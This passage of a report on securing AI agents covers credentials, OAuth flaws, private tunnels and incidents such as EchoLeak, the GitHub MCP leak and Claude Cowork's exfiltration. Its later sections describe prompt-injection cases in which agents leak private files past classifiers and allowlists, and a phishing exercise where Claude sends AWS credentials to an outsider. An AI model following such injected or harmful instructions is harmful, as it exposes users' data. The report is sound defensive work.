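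In October 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that installed it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing the master key for a platform where they ran agents. They removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and its permissions had not been narrowed, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. Required approvals blocked an attempt to alter the release process, but the attacker then used the owner's token to disable them.

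Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the release. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The attack was the second such compromise of LiteLLM in 2026, after one in March. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

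This case makes Anthropic's doubts about narrow scopes look one-sided. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would have given the attacker far less access, however capable the model. It also mattered that the attacker could extract the token from the platform. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults never return stored secrets through their interfaces, so someone who stole a developer's key might use those secrets in a new session but couldn't download them directly.

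Careless installation is a more ordinary danger. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes Wiz's scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Wiz also found a flaw that let callers open MCP sessions without a valid token, and confirmed it was exploitable on hundreds of gateways. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported warnings about two other flaws in October.

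In Tuskira's gateway, an administrator can tie each gateway key to a profile. If a key isn't tied to one, whoever holds it can choose any profile and use all its tools.

### Consent when clients share one client ID

A proxy can also give the wrong client access without anyone stealing a credential. The MCP servers that share one client ID among many clients are an example. The Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

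- The MCP server uses the same client ID with the outside service for all its clients.
- Any new client can register itself with the MCP server.
- The outside service uses a browser cookie to remember that the user has consented to that client ID.
- The MCP server sends the user on to the outside service without first asking for consent to the new client.

Suppose Ana has connected her assistant to a file service through such a server. An attacker registers another client and gets Ana to open a link. The file service recognises the client ID, finds the cookie and skips its consent page, so the attacker's client receives access to Ana's files. The server is a confused deputy because it applies the consent Ana gave for one client to another.

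The developers of the MCP server often cannot change the shared client ID or the cookie, because both depend on the outside service. They therefore need to fix the problem with the separate consent step that MCP requires. The consent page names the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the authorization code. The server must also accept only a return address that exactly matches the registered one. After the user approves, the server creates a single-use random value that expires after, for example, ten minutes, and checks it when the user returns. If the server set this value in the browser before approval, an attacker could skip the consent page.

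### Platforms that hold many users' tokens

*Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, examined platforms that manage OAuth tokens for other developers' agents. Such a platform stores a "connection", which ties a token to one tool, one agent and one user. The agent holds only the connection's ID. When the agent needs the tool, the platform either gives it the token or adds the token to the agent's request, as a credential-injecting proxy would.

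In ordinary OAuth, one application starts the sign-in, receives the token and keeps track of which user is present. With an agent platform, the agent keeps track of the user but the platform receives the token, and the OAuth standards don't cover how the two should coordinate. Vendors designed their own methods, and Luo and colleagues found 16 vulnerable instances.

| Flaw | What could go wrong | Instances | Repair |
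|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | One user completes a sign-in that another user started, and the other user gets the access | 5 | Check that the same user starts and completes it |
| Open redirect | The platform sends the authorization code to an address chosen by an attacker | 2 | Accept only exact matches with a registered address, or don't let the browser set it |
| Client ID confusion | Consent to one agent also lets in another agent with the same client ID | 3 | Give each agent its own client ID |
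| Cross-agent account takeover | The platform confuses two agents' tools and sends one tool's code to the other | 6 | Give every tool of every agent a unique return address, and check it |

The session fixation and open redirect flaws let one user of an agent attack another. To prevent session fixation, a platform can check who completed a sign-in by sending the browser back to the agent, which can identify the user. But if an attacker can change the address the browser is sent to, this fix creates an open redirect. Sending the browser back is also difficult for agents inside messaging apps, because a browser can open the app but can't easily return to the conversation with the agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has users copy a PIN into the chat instead.

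Copilot Studio also had the account takeover flaw. In a demonstration, the victim's agent accepted sign-ins only from the victim's own organisation, so the attacker could not sign in directly. The attacker built a separate agent on the same platform and, after the victim clicked once, could sign in to the victim's agent as the victim, with access to all the data and tools the agent offered that person. Microsoft fixed the flaw. At the time of the talk, vendors had fixed eight of the 16 instances and were working on one more.

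Per-user tokens don't prevent these attacks. After session fixation, for example, the token correctly identifies Ana and has the right audience, so the service accepts it. The mistake is in the platform's record, which links Ana's token to someone else's account, and the service never receives that record.

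## What does a private network link add?

Wiz could scan thousands of LiteLLM gateways because anyone on the internet could reach them. A private network link lets a company connect an agent to a system that has no public address. The link can be a cloud private endpoint, which gives a service an address inside the company's cloud network. It can also be an outbound-only tunnel, in which a program inside the company's network opens a connection to the agent's provider, and the provider sends requests back over that connection.

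### Private endpoints

The large cloud providers sell private endpoints as AWS PrivateLink, Azure Private Link and Google's Private Service Connect. Suppose a company wants its staff to use an agent on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, without going over the public internet. Microsoft describes a setup with three main parts:

1. An administrator creates a private endpoint for the Foundry resource, and the endpoint takes an address in the company's virtual network.
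2. Azure changes the records that translate the resource's name into an address. A machine inside the network that looks up the name now gets the private address, while a machine elsewhere still gets the public one.
3. The administrator turns off public network access.

A company that forgets step 3 has added a private link but left public access on. Mistakes in step 2 can also go unnoticed. If the company's own name server doesn't use the new records, it returns the public address. If public access is still on, staff then connect over the internet without seeing an error.

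This endpoint carries requests to the agent. An agent that needs to reach the company's databases has to connect in the other direction, and the providers have separate features for that.

On AWS, AgentCore places network interfaces with private addresses in the company's network, and firewall rules called security groups limit where the agent can connect. In an example from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the agent may open connections only to one database, and the database accepts connections only from the agent's security group. Agents with the same network settings share interfaces, so a rule can't allow one of them and block another. The agent has no internet access by default, but AgentCore's browser tool needs it. A company that adds an internet route for the browser may give its agent both access to private data and a way to send that data out.

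Google runs agents in its own network, which has no access to the customer's network. Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime* describes an interface that connects the two. The connection is transitive, according to Google Cloud's *Set up a Private Service Connect interface for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, so it can extend to other networks connected to the customer's, including on-premises networks. An administrator who wants the agent to use only one database therefore needs firewall rules that block its access to everything else.

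Foundry sends every tool call through a proxy dedicated to the customer's project. But Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* shows that when an agent runs the customer's own code, any traffic the code sends outside a tool call leaves directly through the agent's network interface. A company that monitors only the proxy would miss this traffic. Some tools, including web search and the tool that reads SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, use the public internet even when the rest of the setup is private. Microsoft suggests blocking these tools if company rules require all traffic to stay on a private network.

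### Endpoint policies

A private endpoint on AWS can have an endpoint policy, which lists who may perform which actions on which resources through the endpoint. A request must satisfy both this policy and the service's own permissions (AWS, 2019).

If nobody writes a policy for a private endpoint, the default allows every action on every resource. Wittig (2021), in *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?*, pointed out that for S3, the AWS storage service, this means the endpoint connects to every customer's buckets (the containers that hold their files), not just the company's own. Someone with access to the private network could copy data to a bucket outside the company, even if the network had no internet connection. A manipulated agent could do the same.

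AWS publishes a much narrower policy for AgentCore, which needs S3 to load the agent's software. The policy allows only reads, and only from the bucket that holds the software. If the agent also saves reports, the company has to add its own bucket to the policy.

Endpoint policies are less useful for separating users. AWS says that callers who use an OAuth token to reach Agent Registry, its catalogue of agents and tools, have no AWS identity, so the policy treats them all alike. It can let them search one registry and not another, but it can't allow one user and refuse a second. The service has to make that distinction when it checks the token. Some AWS services don't support endpoint policies, and AWS allows full access through endpoints to services that other companies run.

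A company can also write a rule that makes the service accept a credential only if the request comes from an approved network. AWS recommends adding this to identity checks for customers who share an agent. It helps against stolen credentials but not against a manipulated agent, which is already on the approved network.

VPC Service Controls, which set a boundary around a customer's Google Cloud services, can apply rules based on an agent's identity and on whether a tool call only reads data. According to Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter*, they can't control access to MCP servers outside Google Cloud, so a document server that a company runs elsewhere would need another check.

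### A request through Anthropic's MCP tunnels

Anthropic offers tunnels to MCP servers as a research preview. The company runs two programs inside its network: `cloudflared`, a connector from the network company Cloudflare, and a proxy from Anthropic. Suppose Ana asks Claude about a contract on an internal document server. Anthropic describes the route:

1. Before Ana asks anything, `cloudflared` opens a connection to Cloudflare's network and keeps it open. The company's firewall doesn't have to admit any incoming connections.
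2. Claude sends the tool call to an address such as `docs.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com`, where `abc123` identifies the company's tunnel and `docs` the server. These addresses accept connections only from Claude.
3. Cloudflare carries the request over the open connection. It can't read the contents, because a second, inner layer of encryption runs from Anthropic to the company's proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and looks up `docs` in a list of routes that the administrator has written.
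5. The proxy checks that the server's address is within a permitted range. By default, this means the address ranges that private networks use.
6. The proxy forwards the request to the document server, which should check Ana's access token like any other MCP server. The answer returns the same way.

"Outbound-only" refers to who opens the connection. The tool calls themselves still travel into the company's network.

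#### What Cloudflare and Anthropic can see

Cloudflare receives the public address and a fingerprint of the machine running `cloudflared`, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of the traffic. It could tell that a company uses its tunnel heavily on Monday mornings, but not which contracts employees ask about. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* adds that an agreement restricts what Cloudflare may do with this information.

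The inner encryption ends at Anthropic, so Anthropic can read both the requests and the answers. It has to read them, because the model can't answer Ana's question without the text of the contract.

#### Stolen tunnel credentials

The tunnel depends on two secrets, a token that connects the company's software to the tunnel and a private key for the inner encryption. An attacker with both could impersonate the company's proxy and read incoming requests, including the access tokens of everyone who uses the tunnel.

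If a company suspects this, Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* advises it to stop the software, disconnect the MCP servers from its agents and archive the tunnel, which invalidates the tunnel's token. The company should then replace any OAuth tokens that the affected servers issued. The private key is stored inside the company's network, so an attacker who has it may also be inside, where they could use Ana's token to contact a private document server that outsiders can't reach.

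Access tokens can also leak between the proxy and the MCP server. Anthropic's example uses unencrypted HTTP there, so anyone who can read that traffic could copy the tokens. Encrypting the connection prevents this, and running the proxy on the same machine as the server keeps the tokens off the network.

### OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel

OpenAI's tunnel also starts inside the customer's network, but it fetches requests instead of waiting for them to arrive. When ChatGPT makes a tool call, OpenAI puts it in a queue. A program called `tunnel-client` checks the queue over ordinary HTTPS, and OpenAI can hold the HTTPS request open until there is a call to send, a method called long polling. The program passes the call to the MCP server and posts the answer back. Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, explains that OpenAI chose this design because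 company firewalls already handle outgoing HTTPS and the client takes only as much work as it can process.

| | Anthropic's MCP tunnels | OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Company that carries the traffic | Cloudflare, which can't read the contents | OpenAI |
| How a request reaches the customer | Over a connection that stays open | The client collects it from a queue |
| What limits the destination | Named routes and permitted address ranges | MCP servers and web interfaces that the customer has configured |
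| Who can use a tunnel | The organisation that created it | Every organisation or workspace linked to it |
| Main secrets to protect | Tunnel token and private keys | API key for the client |

Kurylenko argues against tunnels from outside companies because they add another supplier to review and another party that sees metadata. Anthropic's design has this disadvantage, though its inner encryption means the outside company sees only metadata. In both designs the model's provider handles the content, so a company worried about confidential documents has little reason to prefer either.

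The API key is the main weakness in OpenAI's design. Someone who stole it could presumably run their own client and collect requests meant for the company. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* offers client certificates as a further check.

Some internal systems have an ordinary web interface but no MCP server. For these, `tunnel-client` includes a component called Harpoon. An administrator registers each permitted system under a label, along with the methods that callers may use and limits on response size. The agent selects a system by its label and can't supply an address, so an injected instruction can't direct it to an unregistered system. A manipulated agent can still misuse a registered system, for example by making changes in a payroll system that accepts them through its label.

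By default, OpenAI also limits each application that uses a tunnel to 600 requests a minute and each response to 10 MiB. These limits protect OpenAI's service, not the customer's data. At the maximum rate, responses could carry nearly 6 GiB out of the network every minute.

### What a link does not check

Some internal servers have no sign-in because only a few people can connect to them. Suppose a server holds notes on job candidates, and only machines in the recruitment office can connect to it. If the company adds a tunnel and makes the server available in Claude, employees in other departments may be able to read the notes through Claude. Their requests come over a connection that the server accepts, and nothing in the requests identifies who sent them.

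To prevent this, Anthropic tells customers to require OAuth on every server behind a tunnel, so that employees sign in with their own accounts. AWS enforces part of this itself. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway VPC Egress for Gateway Targets*, a gateway that leads to a private endpoint can't accept unauthenticated callers unless the customer has added its own code to handle their requests.

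Sign-in can be harder to arrange when the authorization server is also private. OpenAI's tunnel passes on information about where to sign in, but it doesn't automatically make the authorization server reachable from outside. An administrator may be tempted to turn sign-in off to get the connection working, which would leave the network as the server's only protection.

Neither company's tunnel distinguishes a request to delete a contract from a request to read one.

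A private link also doesn't hide the data it carries from the company that runs the model. A contract sent over the link still becomes part of the model's input on Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems. The agent can then pass the text to any other tool it has, including one that connects to the public internet. A tunnel to a hosted model is therefore the wrong choice for a document that must not leave the company that owns it, however secure the tunnel is.

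### Does a link make a company safer?

Kurylenko prefers tunnels to other ways of connecting an internal server to a hosted agent. A tunnel gives strangers less opportunity to break in than a public endpoint does, and it exposes less than a virtual private network, which usually opens up far more than one server.

The comparison is less favourable if the company would otherwise not have connected the server at all. Anthropic recommends tunnels for servers available only inside the network, and says servers already on the internet don't need one. Once the company adds a tunnel, an instruction injected into an email can make a hosted agent access such a server, which was impossible before. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's network, only a way to get text in front of the agent.

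A broad link also puts neighbouring systems at risk. Aviatrix's *Contain Gemini Enterprise Agents* lists movement from the agent's network to other systems among the dangers on Google's agent platform. Aviatrix sells firewalls to prevent such movement, but Google's *Agent Engine (ADK) PSC SWP Integration* gives the concern some support, since it describes an interface that lets the provider's network start connections to various destinations in the customer's network.

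How much of the internal network a link reaches therefore matters more than whether the link is private. A tunnel to one document server with a read-only search tool adds little risk. A bridge to the whole internal network, with default firewall rules, could add more risk than a well-secured public endpoint for that one server.

Who decides to create the link also matters. Kurylenko presents it as an advantage that developers can connect a server on their laptop without waiting for a firewall change, but network teams often use that wait to ask what the server does. OpenAI replaces some of this control with permissions. An administrator has to grant the right to create or use tunnels, and workspace rules govern who can add an MCP server to ChatGPT. If a company gives every developer both rights, they can connect servers without anyone else reviewing them.

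### Requests redirected to internal addresses

An attacker who can't contact an internal system may be able to make other software contact it for them. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is a confused deputy problem in which the software's authority comes from its place on the network.

During sign-in, an MCP client fetches several addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply the address of an internal system instead. The client then sends a request to that system from inside the firewall, and an error message may reveal information about it. In a cloud network, the most damaging target is often the internal address where servers get their credentials.

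Model Context Protocol recommends that clients running on servers block private address ranges and apply this check to every redirect. A domain name can resolve to a harmless address when the client checks it and to an internal one a moment later, so the client should connect to the address it checked. The guidance advises developers against writing their own address check, because attackers can write addresses in unusual formats that homemade checks miss.

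Anthropic's tunnel proxy needs the opposite rule because it has to connect to internal servers. By default, it permits private addresses and refuses all others. This blocks public destinations and the usual address for cloud credentials. But the permitted ranges contain about 17.9 million addresses, probably including every other system on the company's internal network. If someone changes a route or a name record, the proxy could send requests to the payroll database, and the check would allow them. Anthropic therefore tells customers to permit the smallest ranges that cover their MCP servers, which can be one address if there is only one server.

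The proxy checks requests to the MCP server but not the requests that server then makes. If the server offers a tool that opens any address the model supplies, a manipulated agent can use it to explore the internal network. Anthropic leaves it to customers to restrict what their MCP servers can contact. The simplest precaution is not to put such a tool behind a tunnel.

### Name lookups

An agent with no route to the internet may still be able to send data there by looking up a domain name. If the company's name server can't resolve the name itself, it may pass the query on until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner, who can then see the name. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data hidden in the name, even though the agent never opened a connection to the attacker's machine.

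Aviatrix lists this among the risks for agents on Google's platform. Firewall rules for web traffic don't prevent it, because DNS lookups use a different protocol and often go through a name server that the network has to allow. A company can block lookups sent directly to outside name servers and set its own name server to answer only for approved domains.

Blocking DNS lookups completely is rarely practical, since agents need them to find internal services whose addresses change. Google therefore lets agents use the customer's private DNS records. The customer can keep a separate set of records for agents, with only the names they need, so a manipulated agent can't use lookups to find the company's other systems.

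## What have published incidents shown?

Published cases from 2025 and 2026 show how these limits have worked in practice, but they are a selected sample. Security firms publish the demonstrations that worked, often alongside a product they sell that would have stopped them. Companies rarely describe attacks that nobody outside noticed, and some attacks leave too little evidence to describe. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

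The number of published cases is a poor guide to how often attackers use stolen tokens or prompt injection. In the cases below, the criminals who stole data used stolen tokens, while every prompt injection was a researcher's demonstration. Attackers may prefer tokens, but the difference may also reflect what gets detected. A stolen token tends to leave evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar address, whereas a manipulated agent's requests come from the usual software with the usual credential.

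### One user's access, misused

#### GitHub's MCP server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a demonstration in which the security company's researchers connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had several private repositories and a public one, where any GitHub user could post a bug report. Text posted in the public repository manipulated the agent into copying private information to a place anyone could read. The leaked information included details of the private repositories, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

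GitHub allowed the requests because the user was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one. The token limited the agent to that user's private repositories, but everything that leaked belonged to that user.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf injection detectors also miss this attack.

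Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone, because the server's code has no flaw to patch. It recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and it sells software that can enforce a stricter rule of one repository per session. Reading a private repository is fine and so is writing to a public one, but reading the first and then writing to the second in one session is dangerous. An ordinary access token can't enforce this rule because the service checks each request separately, without considering earlier ones.

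A fine-grained GitHub token limited to the public repository would also have prevented the leak. Someone who works in both public and private repositories would need two tokens and separate sessions, which is inconvenient but probably tolerable. Neither measure restricts other tools, so an agent with email access could still send a private file to a stranger.

The NSA likewise blames broad permissions, saying that users gave the MCP tools blanket access instead of limiting them to particular repositories. It says this let "malicious or compromised tools" move private content into public repositories. But all the tools in Invariant Labs' demonstration were genuine, so vetting the tools alone would not have revealed the problem.

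In August, GitHub (2025) announced a partial fix, in which its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. This could stop an agent from publishing an access token, but not private details such as a salary or a plan to move house, which don't look like credentials.

#### A second server with no access of its own

In another demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious one. The agent's model read the malicious server's tool descriptions, which manipulated the agent into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The attackers needed no WhatsApp credential. An audience check would not have stopped the attack, because the agent used the trusted server's access for WhatsApp, the service it was meant for.

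The malicious server had a harmless description at installation and changed it later. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change at any time after a user approves it, and suggests trying unfamiliar tools on fake data first. A short trial could have ended before this server's description changed.

#### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and any files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Copilot that the company Aim Security found in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee a single email, and when Copilot later retrieved it while answering a question, the email could make Copilot leak confidential material. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

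Three safeguards failed in turn. A classifier for detecting injected instructions missed the email, and a filter for outside links missed one way of writing them. The application also restricted which domains its pages could load content from, but a Microsoft service on the approved list forwarded the data to an outside address.

The leak happened when the application displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send email on its own, so an administrator reviewing its tools might have missed this way of sending data out. Even if every tool is read-only, an agent's capabilities depend partly on how the host application handles the model's text.

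The flaw gave outsiders only what the targeted employee could read, and they still could not query Copilot directly. Reddy and Gujral call this a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms, which is too strong.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in regular use, but only Aim's researchers are known to have used it.

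Microsoft's changes strip some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it. They also reportedly let customers keep outside email out of Copilot's input in some situations. Excluding the email is more thorough because it does not depend on recognising an attack, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about the supplier.

### An approved address used as an exit

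Data also left through an approved domain in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected, and an allowlist limits where that code can connect. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after Anthropic released the product as a research preview. The software developer Simon Willison linked to it on 14 January in a blog post with the same title (Willison, 2026).

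In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had given Cowork a folder of property documents and uploaded a file containing hidden instructions. Cowork sent one of the documents, a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to an attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route.

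The virtual machine worked as intended. The agent couldn't read files outside the folder, and the user's stored credentials remained outside the machine. The allowlist checked the address correctly but still failed. It included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it, but the API also accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. The attacker had supplied a key for a different account, and the proxy didn't check whose key a request carried.

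PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem. At Cowork's release, Anthropic advised users to avoid sharing sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to expect this of people who don't program. The objection is persuasive because even a careful user would have recognised the upload address as Anthropic's.

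#### The repair

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects a request if hidden instructions supply another customer's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a request that Cowork sends with the attacker's key from one the attacker sends from their own account. Only software on the user's side can detect that the request came from the user's session, not the attacker's.

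A proxy that overwrites credentials, as Docker's does, should have prevented this leak too. It would have replaced the attacker's key with the user's, so the file would have gone to the user's own account.

#### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic's allowlist included its own API so that Cowork could call a model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that address.

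EchoLeak is a more extreme case. The approved Microsoft service could fetch other addresses, so approving its domain in effect approved addresses that were not on the list. AWS's default endpoint policy for storage has a similar weakness.

Before approving an address, an administrator needs to know whether strangers can have accounts there and whether the service can pass data on. If either is true, the proxy should also check the account or the operation. This is manageable for a dozen addresses but hard for several hundred, especially since a service can add an upload feature after the administrator has approved its address.

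A drawback of the virtual machine was that companies' security software could not monitor activity inside it for attacks. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### A harmful instruction from the user

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which the user gave the agent the attacker's instructions. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like a routine set of tasks, but one task was to send the AWS credentials stored on the employee's computer to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and when Anthropic tried it 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

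That result measures how reliably the model followed one prompt. Anthropic describes only one employee who fell for such an email, so the incident can't tell us how many others would.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, with access to files, the command line and the network. Its model-level defences depend partly on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A per-user token would not have helped either, because the agent was acting for the right employee with that employee's own credentials.

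According to Anthropic, only limits outside the model could have prevented the theft. It names a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default but lets the agent read files. With those settings, only the network block would protect the credentials, and the agent could still send them to an approved address that accepts uploads. If a proxy outside the sandbox had held the credentials, the agent would have had none to steal.

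After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

Asking for consent also fails to protect the user if the software acts before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code in which code ran too early. In the simplest case, settings in a downloaded project took effect before the user said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to process those settings only after the user answers.

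### Stolen tokens

#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites and connected it to services such as Salesforce, which stores customer records. In August 2025, attackers used Drift's tokens to take data from many of those companies without needing to manipulate the agent.

According to Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

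Cloudflare was one of them. It had used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, but the stolen credential could read the text of its support cases. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 13–16 | The attacker studied how Cloudflare stored its cases and how much data there was |
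| 17 | The attacker exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare |

Some customers had pasted passwords, logs or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers' main aim was to collect credentials like these. An integration that can read support cases may therefore also give access to other systems, even though its list of permissions doesn't include them.

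The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, these tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and not to any others at the same company.

Short token lifetimes would have done little to stop the attackers, because they also had refresh tokens. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account and now replaces those services' secrets weekly. This schedule would have interrupted the attack only if a replacement had fallen between 12 and 17 August.

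Cloudflare also recommends accepting such credentials only from known network addresses. This is more promising, because the final export came from a server at DigitalOcean, a hosting company, and a rule allowing only Drift's own servers would have blocked it. But the attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to send the request from there.

Although the export job had been deleted, Cloudflare used other logs to reconstruct the theft, including the addresses the attacker had used and the exact time of the export.

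#### Context AI and Vercel

In 2026, a theft from another agent product led to a break-in at Vercel, the cloud hosting company. Context AI had offered a consumer product whose agents could act in users' other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, says an intruder entered its AWS environment in March and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

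According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and from there reached internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep keys and passwords. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of others.

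The token belonged to one employee, but that employee's access led to many customers' secrets. Vercel's protection for sensitive variables, which prevents anyone from reading them back after they are saved, appears to have worked. Vercel told customers to replace the variables that lacked this protection and has since released stronger defaults. It closed the incident on 16 October.

Vercel traces the attack to the compromise of Context AI. Context AI points out that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access. Both explanations are plausible, and fixing either problem might have prevented the attack. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the employee could not have connected Context AI's on their own.

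Context AI's response in March was also incomplete. It investigated, informed one affected customer and shut down the servers, but it didn't realise until April, after Vercel provided information, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel the tokens stored on it. LiteLLM's developers made a similar mistake when they removed a published key without revoking it. A company that stores other people's tokens should revoke all of them after a break-in, even before it knows which ones the intruder copied.

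### Another customer's data

Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in its MCP server on 4 June 2025. No outsider had attacked the server. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's warning to customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts "to other Asana MCP users". According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), the data could have included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected.

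*NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, reports that Asana users could see only the types of data their permissions covered, but could see them in other customers' accounts. It attributes the fault to incomplete enforcement of access controls. The server apparently checked which types of data a user could open, but didn't always check which customer the data belonged to.

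Customers could have done little to prevent this. It could have happened even if an employee's token was correct and narrow, and a proxy or private link would have passed along the wrong company's data as it would any other response. The only sure protection was to leave Asana's MCP server off, which customers could do because it was optional.

Asana took the server offline and fixed the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, a copy of Asana's status posts, shows the server unavailable on 5 June and due to return on 17 June. The fix could not remove data that had already reached another company. SANS advised administrators to check AI-generated summaries and answers as well as access logs, because an assistant might have included another customer's tasks in a report without anyone noticing.

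### Which limits held

| Case | Limit that held | Limit that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 (demonstration) | Access to one user's repositories only | No separation between that user's public and private repositories |
| WhatsApp and a malicious MCP server (demonstration) | None reported | Approval of a server that later changed |
| EchoLeak, found January 2025 (demonstration) | Access to one employee's data only | Injection classifier, link filter and list of approved domains |
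| Claude Cowork, January 2026 (demonstration) | Virtual machine and selected folder | Allowlist that didn't check which account a request used |
| Anthropic phishing exercise, February 2026 | None reported | Model-level defences; no effective block on files or outgoing traffic |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 (attack) | Email tokens limited to connected accounts | Protection of stored tokens; no effective limit on where they worked |
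| Context AI and Vercel, 2026 (attack) | Protection for sensitive variables, as far as Vercel reports | Protection of stored tokens; no block on "Allow All" |
| Asana, June 2025 (software fault) | Limits on types of data | Separation between customers |

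## What can a manipulated agent still do?

A manipulated agent can make any request that its credential permits, its proxy forwards and its network can deliver. If *C*, *P* and *N* are the sets of requests that pass each of these limits, the agent's reach is their overlap:

Reach = *C* ∩ *P* ∩ *N*

In this section, a request includes the service, the operation and the arguments, so sending an email to a colleague and sending the same email to a stranger are different requests. If Ana's assistant works behind all three limits, four requests might turn out as follows.

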